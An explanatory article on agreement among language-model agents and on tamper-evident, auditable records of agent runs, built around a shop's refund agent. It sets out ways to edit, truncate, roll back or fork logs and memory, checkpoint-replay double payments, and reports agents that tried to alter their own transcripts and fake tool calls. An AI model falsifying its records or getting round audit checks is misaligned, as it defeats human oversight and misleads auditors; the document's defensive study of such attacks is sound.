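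Honest evaluators disagreed a lot in this example, and some of their rankings were wrong. One incorrect answer received a combined score of 83.0, ahead of correct answers with 80.4 and 55.6. The malicious workers were also easy to recognise, because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that evaluators with correlated errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent evaluators, so the limit on useful voters applies to them too.

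### Agreement without an attacker

Voting systems usually use ordinary software to count votes, but *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking to each other. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, all agents announced a number with a reason, read the other announcements and voted on whether to stop. A run counted as valid if the agents stopped within 50 rounds and all honest agents had settled on the same number, which had to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers.

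The agents had no reason to prefer any number. In the first 600 runs none of them was hostile, yet only 41.6 per cent of those runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. With no hostile agents, ordinary code could solve the task in one round, for example by always choosing the lowest number.

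Most failures were timeouts, so the agents had trouble mainly with what distributed-systems engineers call *liveness* (the system eventually decides) rather than *safety* (it never decides wrongly). Adding one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones reduced agreement further, but the group still rarely settled on an invalid number. In the shop, customers would more often wait indefinitely for a refund than get the wrong one.

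Including a warning about possible attackers in the instructions for Qwen3-14B also lowered valid agreement from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although no hostile agents were present in either case.

The hostile agents had less freedom than the traitors in the 1982 problem, because the software forced them to send the same message to everyone. But both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones might agree more reliably. Berdoz and colleagues also tried only one hostile strategy, with 25 runs per setting.

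### When correct answers differ

Classical replication assumes that copies are *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs in the same order always produce the same output. Under that assumption, if two copies give different answers, at least one must be faulty. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two agents can give different answers without either being faulty.

Exact-match voting can pick the wrong answer when correct answers differ in wording. Suppose five agents each write an apology to a customer, and an attacker controls two of them. The three honest agents write good emails in different words, while the attacker's two agents send identical bad ones. The bad email wins with two votes, because each good email gets only one. The $2f+1$ rule does not apply here because it assumes that correct answers match.

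The shop could group emails by meaning, as the Six Sigma Agent does, but the software that decides what counts as similar then becomes a trusted component. The shop could also run the model once, record the output and have all the machines agree on the recorded text. The classical guarantees then apply in full, but they ensure only that the copies are identical, so a bad email would reach every machine.

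Some questions have no single right answer, such as how much goodwill credit to give a customer whose parcel came late. Under the standard definition, a Byzantine agreement protocol must choose a particular value only if all honest participants start with it. If three honest agents propose 10, 15 and 20 euros, the protocol may settle on a different amount, including one that an attacker proposed. Patel and colleagues accordingly describe their system as less suitable for subjective tasks, although one of their three applications, routing support tickets, involves some subjective decisions.

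For amounts of money, a trusted program can still offer a weaker guarantee by taking the median. If an attacker adds two votes for 500 euros to the three honest proposals, the median is 20 euros. As long as most agents are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals, so the attacker can raise the credit only as far as the highest one. Written replies can't be ranked this way, so the shop might let the agents vote on the order number, the payee and the amount, and let one of them word the email.

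## Tampering with the record and how it is detected

Even if the agents vote for the right refund, the run record is the shop's only way to find out later what they decided and paid. Someone who changes that record can mislead an investigator. They can also mislead the agent, because a harness that restarts after a crash uses the same record to decide what to do next.

### How a deleted record leads to a second payment

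Suppose the agent has refunded 80 euros on order 4417 and all four records are in the log. An employee who can edit the log is a friend of the customer. The employee deletes record 4, the payment service's reply, and restarts the harness. The harness finds a payment call without a result, as it would after a crash mid-call, and sends the call again.

The idempotency key in record 3 should prevent a second payment, so the employee deletes record 3 as well. The harness then finds a decision to refund 80 euros but no record of a payment attempt, so it issues a new call. The friend receives another 80 euros unless the harness derives the same key from the order number every time.

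An attacker can get the same result without altering the record. *Safe to Resume?* describes an attack on LangGraph, an agent framework that saves a checkpoint only when a workflow step finishes. In the attacked workflow, one step made a payment and fetched the receipt. The attacker ran the receipt service and returned an error after the money had gone out. The step never finished, so LangGraph went back to a checkpoint where the payment was approved but still pending, and the workflow paid again.

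Recovery can fail whether a workflow records a payment before or after making it. The researchers built 96 workflows with outside effects, such as payments and messages, and interrupted each one between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the workflow acted first. It went wrong in 93 when the workflow recorded first, because recovery then skipped actions that had never happened.

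Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a repeated request differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zheng of CP-WBFT) restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before a bank transfer. The agent wrote a new reference number each time, so the simulated bank's duplicate check did not recognise the request. The payment was made twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a restore. In another test, an insider rewound the agent to the moment after a manager's approval and reused the single-use approval for a different customer. Both attempts succeeded against a server that checked only the approval's signature, but a server with a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

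The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback a new attack surface and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback mechanism.

### Seven ways to tamper

Someone with access to the refund agent's log could do any of the following:

- *Edit*: change 80 euros to 800 in an existing record.
- *Insert*: add a manager's approval that nobody gave.
- *Delete*: remove record 3 from the middle of the log.
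- *Truncate*: cut off the end of the log, starting with record 4.
- *Reorder*: move an approval from after the payment to before it.
- *Roll back*: replace the log, or the agent's saved memory, with an older copy that was genuine at the time.
- *Equivocate*: keep two versions, and show one to the payment company and the other to an auditor.

Truncation and rollback are hard to detect because what remains was once the genuine record, so a search for forged entries finds nothing. Equivocation, where different readers receive different versions of the record, is even harder to detect because each version can be flawless on its own. The fraud shows only when two readers compare their versions.

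The defences below differ mainly in whom they stop. The employee has the password to the log's database but cannot access the machine that runs the harness. An intruder on that machine can also read any key stored there. The shop's management controls both the database and the machine, and may want to rewrite the record before a dispute.

The intruder could be the agent itself. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to alter their own transcripts, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that they also had limited success in faking tool calls.

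### Checksums and hash chains

The simplest protection is a *checksum*, a short value that the harness computes from a record and stores next to it. If the record and its checksum no longer match, the data has changed. This works well against failing disks and interrupted writes, but it does not stop the employee, who can compute a new checksum for an edited record or delete a record together with its checksum.

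A *hash chain* ties each record to all the earlier ones. If $r_i$ is record $i$, $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end, the digest stored with each record is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

with a fixed starting value $h_0$, such as a row of zeros. The digest $h_4$ depends on record 4 and on $h_3$, which depends on record 3 and on $h_2$, and so on. It therefore changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders any of the four records.

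The harness must turn a record into bytes the same way every time, because two programs that write the same fields in different orders would get different digests and cause a false alarm. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026), a design for robot logs, avoids this by sorting the fields alphabetically before hashing. Its chain exposed all 412 corruptions that the test software introduced into records of 103 simulated robot runs.

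A deliberate attacker can do better than random corruption. Suppose the employee has taken 720 euros from the refund account and wants order 4417 to account for the missing money. The employee changes 80 to 800 in records 2, 3 and 4, and then recomputes the digests. (The digests in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

| Record | Original content | Original digest | New content | New digest |
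|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Ticket about order 4417 | 5c1e | Unchanged | 5c1e |
| 2. Decision | Refund 80 euros | a07b | Refund 800 euros | 3b60 |
| 3. Payment call | Pay 80 euros | 91d4 | Pay 800 euros | c85f |
| 4. Result | 80 euros paid | e2f8 | 800 euros paid | 7a09 |

If the employee changed only the text, a verifier would compute 3b60 for record 2, find a07b in the log and report a mismatch. Replacing that one digest would only move the mismatch to record 3. But hashing needs no secret, so the employee can replace all three digests in a fraction of a second. Every digest then matches, and the verifier accepts the log.

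The only remaining trace is that the chain now ends in 7a09 instead of e2f8, and only someone who kept the old final digest can notice. An *anchor* is a digest that the shop places with a party the record keeper doesn't control. Li acknowledges that an attacker who replaces both the log and every outside checkpoint can build a new, consistent chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges that the same administrator controls the system's log and verifier, and could rewrite the log from any point.

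Shortening the chain takes even less work, because the employee doesn't have to compute any digests. If the employee deletes record 4 and its digest, the log ends with record 3 and 91d4, just as it did before the payment service replied, and every remaining link is correct. *BioFirewall* points out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so its verifier can take a final digest and a number of entries from an outside source. If the shop's accountant had noted "four entries, e2f8", the verifier could detect the missing record, but a note made after record 3 would match the shortened log.

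### Keys that the harness erases

In a *keyed chain*, the harness computes each link with a message authentication code and a secret key $K$ instead of a plain hash:

$$h_i = \text{MAC}_K(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The employee can still change 80 to 800 but can't compute the new digests without the key. Truncating the log is still possible because it requires no new digest. An intruder on the harness machine can rewrite the whole log, since the harness needs the key for every entry and must have access to it.

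Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this intruder in 1998 by changing the key after every entry. A separate trusted machine keeps a copy of the starting key $K_1$. The logging machine uses $K_1$ for record 1, computes the next key with

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

and erases the old one. After record 4 it holds only $K_5$. An intruder who arrives at that point can compute $K_6$ and all later keys, but changing record 2 would require $K_2$, and nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine can derive every key from $K_1$ and check the whole log. Keys with this property are *forward-secure*: stealing today's key does not help anyone to forge yesterday's entries.

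Forward-secure keys also help against truncation. If the intruder cuts the log back to three records, the next entry must use $K_4$, which the logging machine would still hold if it had stopped there. The intruder has only $K_5$, so they can't continue the log from record 3, and the trusted machine discovers the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. When the logging machine closes a log properly, it writes a final record and erases the last key, so nobody can later forge an earlier ending.

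Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can still alter that entry. Entries written after the break-in are worthless as evidence because the intruder controls what the machine records, which could include a fake break-in hours after the real one. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion. Preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. If the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, it can simply send each entry there as it occurs.

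The scheme also offers little protection against the shop's management. Anyone who controls the trusted machine has $K_1$ and can forge every entry from the beginning, and an outsider cannot check the log without gaining the same ability to forge it.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

Digital signatures separate checking from writing. If the harness signs the final digest, the payment company can check the log but can't forge it, and neither can the employee. An intruder who finds the private key can sign a rewritten log, and the management can sign two conflicting ones. An old log with an old signature still passes, so a signature by itself does not detect rollback. (How far a signature can serve as evidence against its own signer is a question of non-repudiation.)

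A hash chain is also inconvenient for a customer who wants to check one record. To confirm that record 3 belongs to a chain with a known final digest, the customer needs every later record too, including other people's complaints. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For the four refund records, the harness computes

$$m_{12} = H(H(r_1) \,\|\, H(r_2)), \qquad m_{34} = H(H(r_3) \,\|\, H(r_4))$$

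and then the *root*, $M = H(m_{12} \,\|\, m_{34})$. To show that record 3 is in the tree, the shop gives the customer record 3, the digest of record 4 and $m_{12}$. The customer computes $M$ from these and compares it with the root that an outside party holds.

The proof grows slowly because each additional digest doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A proof for a tree of 10,000 records needs only 14 digests. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. Merkle trees also allow *consistency proofs*, which show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates websites use to identify themselves, relies on both kinds of proof.

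A Merkle tree contains no secret, so the employee can build a new one over the edited records as easily as a new chain. The tree reduces the work of checking and keeps other customers' records private, but someone else still has to hold the root.

### What each layer detected in Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods for agents that make thousands of tool calls. Their recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. If $M_t$ is the root of the tree for batch $t$, the recorder computes

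$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

and places $R_t$ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Each $R_t$ depends on the previous one, so the loss of a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

The researchers generated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions: eight spread through the log, and the last two events.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
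|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected tampering at nine of the ten positions tested, which gives the 90 per cent. It missed the last entry because each entry in this design contains the digest of the one before it, so no digest covers the last. A test of all 10,000 positions would presumably have given 99.99 per cent, but the last entry is also the obvious target for someone who wants to hide a payment that has just gone through.

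The attacker in this test was also fairly weak. If the attacker had recomputed the later digests, as the employee did with the refund, the chain alone would have detected nothing. The perfect score for Merkle trees also depends on nobody having replaced the stored roots. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so every event belonged to a finished tree. In a growing log, up to 99 of the latest events have no root yet.

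The result for conflicting histories is the most informative. The researchers recorded a second branch of the log, and both branches passed every internal check. Only a comparison with the roots on the blockchain showed which branch the recorder had committed to. This comparison works if readers already know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. An operator that secretly used two accounts could give each reader a different log with matching anchors, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require operators to publish the account separately.

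Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with all layers, compared with 20 for a plain log, and storage per event rose from 272 to 512 bytes. Preparing and signing the blockchain transaction at the end of a batch took up to about 30 milliseconds. These delays would not be noticeable next to a call to a language model.

### The time since the last anchor

An anchor protects only the records that existed when the shop made it. Suppose the shop anchors its log at 12:00 and 12:10, and an intruder takes over the harness machine at 12:07. Nobody can change the records from before 12:00 without detection. The records from 12:00 to 12:07 were accurate when the harness wrote them, but the intruder can rewrite them before 12:10, and the shop will then anchor the false version. Records written after 12:07 may be false from the start.

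Shorter intervals leave less of the honest history exposed but require more anchors. Assuming one event per second, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the following fees for 100,000 events. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed typical prices, so actual fees could be quite different.

| Events per anchor | Longest exposed period | Ethereum main network | Cheaper secondary network |
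|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The secondary network processes transactions in bulk and settles them on the main network. Its prices are low enough that cost is hardly a reason to accept a long interval.

The anchoring interval can vary. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety system for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. The shop could anchor record 3 before it sends the payment call and record 4 as soon as the reply arrives. Deleting either record would then leave a mismatch, but each refund would have to wait for the anchor.

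Forward-secure keys can protect entries written between anchors. In the example, the harness would have erased the keys for 12:00 to 12:07 before the intruder arrived, so any rewriting of those entries would fail the trusted machine's check. Anchors complement these keys by limiting what the management can do with older entries.

Management can still deliberately delay an anchor, edit the log in the meantime, and blame a network outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone outside has to check whether anchors arrive on schedule.

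### Rolling back an agent's memory

Besides the run record, many agents keep instructions and notes from one session to the next. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker replaces this memory with an older but genuine copy.

In one test, an agent's memory listed which service was authorised to review confidential software changes. Version 1 listed an outside vendor, and version 2 replaced it with an internal service. The attacker stopped the agent and restored version 1, and the user then asked the agent to send a confidential change to the authorised service. An unprotected agent sent it to the outside vendor in all ten trials.

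Five existing defences did little better. Four let the change through in all ten trials, and the fifth did so in seven. One of them signs every memory entry, but the old entries also had valid signatures. Another stores digests of the tool descriptions that the user has approved, but the attacker restored the old digests too. Jin and colleagues explain that any reference the agent keeps with its state is rolled back with that state.

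Their system, ElephantAgent, therefore keeps the reference on other machines. It works in four steps:

1. Before each query, a guard program computes a digest of the agent's memory and tool descriptions.
2. The guard asks an outside ledger for the latest approved digest and includes a fresh random number in the request. The ledger signs its answer together with that number, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
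3. If the two digests differ, the guard stops the query before the model sees anything.
4. After the query, the guard records the new digest in the ledger and only then saves the new state locally.

The agent and the ledger both run on hardware that shields a program's memory from the machine's operator. With this protection, the agent leaked nothing in ten rollback trials, and 140 further attacks on the mechanism also failed. Coding tasks took 2 to 7 per cent longer. These are small tests by the system's own designers, but the reason for the difference is structural and should apply to other agents.

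ElephantAgent protects only the state it hashes. When the attacker changed an ordinary file that the agent later read through a tool, the check passed in all ten trials and the planted text entered the agent's memory. The attacker can also delete the saved state, which stops the session until a user approves the local content again. A crash between a payment and its ledger entry can still cause a second payment, so the refund agent would also need idempotency keys.

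### Who should hold the anchor

Brömme argues that evidence about agents should not depend only on records the agents can reach. If the same company keeps an append-only log, readers must still trust that company. Several kinds of outside party could hold the refund agent's digests, but they could confirm only that a record existed by a certain time, not when the harness created it or whether anything is missing.

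A *timestamp service* signs a digest together with the current time. The technique dates back to work by Haber and Stornetta around 1990 and has an established internet standard. It requires few resources and makes backdating difficult. But the management could obtain timestamps for two versions of the log and show them to different readers, so a timestamp alone does not detect equivocation.

A *transparency log* is a public, append-only list with a Merkle tree over its entries. If the shop has to publish its digests there under one name, anyone who looks can see a second version. The log's operator could still show different lists to different readers, so readers have to compare Merkle roots occasionally. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, combines a trusted timestamp with a Merkle log for each customer.

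A second organisation can be as simple as an accountant who receives the latest digest by email every hour. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for fleets of robots, the machine vendor, software provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same root. If someone deletes a message after an accident, they leave a known gap, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible but doesn't clear the person who deleted it. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a mutual version in which two machines regularly write each other's latest digest into their own logs. An attacker would then have to rewrite both logs to change either one unnoticed.

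The shop and the payment company could do this at almost no cost. It would fail if they colluded, but that is unlikely when they are arguing over money. One of them might more likely lie about which digest it received, so each should sign the digests it sends.

The case for a public blockchain is that nobody has to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared it with signed digests, transparency logs and timestamp services and concluded that only the blockchain has this advantage. They argued this without building or testing the alternatives. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor.

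Many of the cheaper blockchains rely on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage at that operator delays the anchors. The blockchain holds only the root, so if the shop loses the log itself, the root proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

The refund agent deals with a payment company under a contract, which can specify a timestamp service or a transparency log, or require both sides to exchange signed digests. The blockchain's main advantage would therefore matter little to the shop. It would matter more for an agent that trades with strangers, where the parties might not think about evidence until they are in dispute.

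## What an intact record does not prove

If the refund agent's log matches the digest that the accountant received at noon, nobody has changed the entries since then. The entries could still have been wrong or incomplete at noon. An auditor who wants to rely on a record needs four separate properties:

- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the record since its writer wrote it.
- *Authenticity*: the record comes from the writer it names.
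- *Completeness*: every event that should be in the record is in it.
- *Truth*: the contents of the record match what happened.

Hash chains and anchors protect integrity, and signatures establish authenticity. None of them protects completeness or truth.

### A valid log with a false amount

Suppose the employee can now change the harness's code and adds a few lines for a friend's ticket. The harness sends the payment service a request to pay 800 euros on order 4417 but writes 80 in record 3. When the service confirms 800 euros, the harness writes 80 in record 4 and reports 80 to the model. It then pays the employee 50 euros and doesn't record that payment. Finally, it chains the four records, signs the last digest with its own key and sends the digest to the accountant.

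| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Recompute the chain and compare the last digest with the accountant's | Passes |
| Authenticity | Check the signature with the harness's public key | Passes |
| Completeness | Look for payments that are not in the log | Fails, because the 50 euros are missing |
| Truth | Compare the amounts in the log with the amounts paid | Fails, because the log has 80 euros instead of 800 |

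An auditor can run the first two tests with the log, the public key and the accountant's digest. The other two require information from outside the harness, such as the payment service's accounts.

Financial auditors already test for missing and invented entries separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (no events are missing from the record). A log can also include an event but leave out the details that matter. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log entry for a database call that omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

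Records can be misleading even when nobody intends it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) follows tool calls from the harness through a command interpreter and the operating system to the program that runs them. Any step can change the call, and the usual run record doesn't show what the program received. In real-world use, Claude Code's shell tool changed 12.0 per cent of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. An investigator who has only the run record may blame the model for such a change.

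Some designers of sealed logs state these limits. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not aim for completeness. *NovaFabric* guarantees only that its evidence matches what the system observed crossing its boundary, so users still have to trust the software that captures the events.

### The same entries in two worlds

Zhao proves that a party's own log cannot show that the party complied with a rule. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund above 100 euros that the agent paid in March. In one case, the agent paid two such refunds and a manager approved both. In another, the agent also paid a third, for 800 euros, without approval, and the harness never logged it. The log contains the same two entries in both cases, with the same digests, signatures and anchors.

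An auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both worlds. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

The proof assumes that a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads. An independent record is one written by someone whom neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls. The assumption holds if the auditor has only the shop's log. But if the auditor also has the payment service's complete accounts for March, and the agent had no other way to pay, the third refund would appear in those accounts and the assumption would be false.

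Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents any. This makes the result more general, since even a party that invents nothing can't prove compliance from its own log.

The standard of proof is stricter than in ordinary auditing because the verdict must be correct in every scenario consistent with the records. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which auditors use to reach conclusions from imperfect evidence. An auditor who has inspected the harness's code and found no way to make an unlogged payment could reasonably place some trust in the log. But that trust comes from the inspection, and signing the log would not make it more likely to be complete.

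An incomplete log can still help to prove a violation. If the payment service's accounts show that the agent refunded 800 euros, and a complete, independent list of approvals has none for that refund, the shop's claim is false even if other records are missing. The list has to be complete, though. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a storage migration destroys an hour of authorisation records, so the lack of an approval for an email sent in that hour does not prove a violation.

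### False and incomplete records in real harnesses

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept only an append-only log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind.

Language models reviewed the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record in any framework. Human reviewers checked a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just below the team's minimum of 80 per cent. They did not check the verdicts on this property, so the finding of zero in 16 relies on the models.

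The researchers then modified aider, a coding harness, to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that all the tests had passed. They had given aider a hash chain over its own record, and the chain verified on all 28 runs, as it had to, because the harness computed it over whatever it wrote. The experiment is still a useful demonstration for anyone who takes a valid chain as evidence of an accurate record.

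SWE-agent, another coding harness, lost content without any modification. If a model's reply contains more than one tool call or an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again. The saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, this happened in 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records. Most were calls that the harness had refused, so the missing information is mainly about what the model tried to do. The omissions were not deliberate, but an investigator loses the same information as if someone had deleted the calls on purpose.

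Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The problem also depended on the model, because some models send several calls at once more often than others.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot a false record. They used 115 records of coding runs, each in its original version and in a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of 20 people judged whether each version had been altered. Nobody on the panel saw both versions of the same record, and each model judged the two versions in separate sessions.

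| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Clumsier edits would presumably be easier to detect. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew, so professional investigators might do better.

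Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, compared with 7 of 14 that lacked a reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful but only 8 of the 14 with an omission. The invented sentence about the tests was easier to catch. Claude flagged all 14 records that contained it, and DeepSeek flagged 11. A reader can notice that a claimed test run has no output, but a missing reply may leave no visible gap in the record.

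The records still helped the three models identify the software fault, which they named in 74 to 91 per cent of runs with the record and in at most 17 per cent with only the final code. But the models overestimated how well their evidence was supported. Claude Sonnet 5 classed 87 per cent of the passages it cited as backed by something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check put the figure at 69 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 per cent. An investigator who uses a model to review a log should therefore not rely on its own assessment of how well supported its answer is.

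### A second account of the run

A *second writer* is a party outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same run. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points the harness could not avoid. One point was between the harness and the model, where it logged every request and reply. The other was between the harness and the computer, where it logged every program that started and every file that changed.

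Ordinary software then compared this second account, called the ledger, with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger was an omission, and one found only in the record was an invention or a changed entry. Each record format needed a short set of rules, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

The test on 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses was the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. It reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the software flagged every one.

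An earlier test covered 115 altered records in five formats. The comparison flagged 109 of them, although the researchers had written most of the rules for other records. The software also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Adding exemptions for harmless differences reduced these false alarms to one, but the researchers had already seen some of the records by then, which makes the false alarms harder to interpret.

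In another test, a language model was given the rules and the ledger and asked to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and all passed because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version of the software caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that reused a sentence, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

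The shop could make the same mistake. If it only checks whether the payment service made a refund of 80 euros, one refund could confirm two log entries. Each refund should confirm only one entry, and the shop and the payment service should both record a shared identifier, such as the idempotency key.

All these tests used coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and the researchers or their software made all the alterations. The ledger was also incomplete, because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. For that output, the ledger contained only the program's *exit code*, a number that indicates success or failure. One of the two missed alterations was to a last output. The results support comparing two accounts, but the detection rates may not carry over to refunds.

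### Where a second writer can stand

The refund agent has at least three possible second writers: the company that provides the model, a *tool gateway* (software that logs calls from the harness and passes them on to the tools), and the payment service.

| Second writer | Can record | Has no record of |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What the harness sends to the model, and the model's replies | What the harness does with those replies |
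| Tool gateway | The exact payment call and the payment service's reply | The model's reasons, and calls that take another route |
| Payment service | Every instruction it receives and the money it moves | The ticket, the manager's approval and refunds by other means |

The model provider's account would not expose the employee's scheme. It would contain the model's decision to refund 80 euros and the harness's false report that 80 euros had been paid, both of which match the log. The gateway and the payment service would each have a record of the 800 euros and the extra 50.

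Dai and colleagues tested a similar falsification. They changed a harness to replace the output of a failed test with a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the false result also entered the model side of the ledger. The exit codes on the computer side revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and flagged none of the 14 runs without it. A refund has no exit code, so the shop would need the payment service's accounts to detect a false result.

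Systems with several agents have more places to watch. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which outside recorders log model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel, so if someone removes entry 18, the jump from 17 to 19 is visible. Nobody has yet shown that this would be affordable at production scale.

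A mismatch between two records doesn't by itself show what caused it. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway has four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The shop should therefore give the agent its own account with the payment service.

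### Collusion and ways around the second writer

Two matching records are good evidence only if they were produced independently. A gateway that copies its entries from the harness's log would repeat the false figure of 80 euros. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence by who conducts it, which technology it runs on and where its evidence comes from. In the worst case of the paper's mathematical model, an internal audit finds nothing if it uses the same model family as the audited agent and relies on the provider's logs.

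If the employee also administers the gateway, they can delete the same payment from both logs, and the comparison will find no difference. Sardianos and colleagues argue that no design can defeat a colluding recorder within a single *trust domain*, meaning a set of systems under common control. At most, a design can make the altered logs contradict records held elsewhere. In the shop's case, the deleted payment would still appear in the payment company's accounts.

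Dai and colleagues had the same problem with their own ledger, because whoever ran the test environment could have rewritten it. They therefore compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services receiving an agent's actions write signed receipts for them, but acknowledges that these outside services could also collude with the agent's operator and issue false receipts. A payment company has less reason to do so if the shop pays it for every refund and checks the total against its own bank statement.

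An agent can also act without a second writer recording the action. *Notarized Agents* notes that if an agent uses no service that issues receipts, its owner has an empty log and can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Dai and colleagues prevented this in the GPT-5.5 runs by confining each harness to a network whose only exit led through their logging software. A gateway would give the shop the same protection, but only for actions that can be forced through it.

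Suppose the agent can also issue gift vouchers by writing directly to the shop's database. It could give the friend an 800-euro voucher and leave it out of the log, and the payment service's accounts would still match the log. Sardianos and colleagues say an operator has to list all such unwatched channels before it can claim a record is complete. The shop's list might include vouchers, replacement items and discounts on future orders.

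## Non-repudiation and the proof of who acted

Suppose the payment company's records show a refund of 800 euros on order 4417, but the shop's log shows one of 80. The shop says its agent never asked for 800 euros, and the payment company says it did. A judge who trusts neither company needs evidence that neither could have forged.

Non-repudiation is evidence that lets such a third party reject a false denial. Its kinds differ in what someone might deny:

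- *Non-repudiation of origin* is evidence that a party sent a message. The payment company needs it to show that the instruction to pay 800 euros came from the shop.
- *Non-repudiation of receipt* is evidence that a party received a message. The shop needs it if the payment company claims that an instruction never arrived.
- *Non-repudiation of action* is evidence that a party did or authorised something, such as moving the money.

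*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) gives the first two as the classical meaning of non-repudiation and extends the term to agents' actions.

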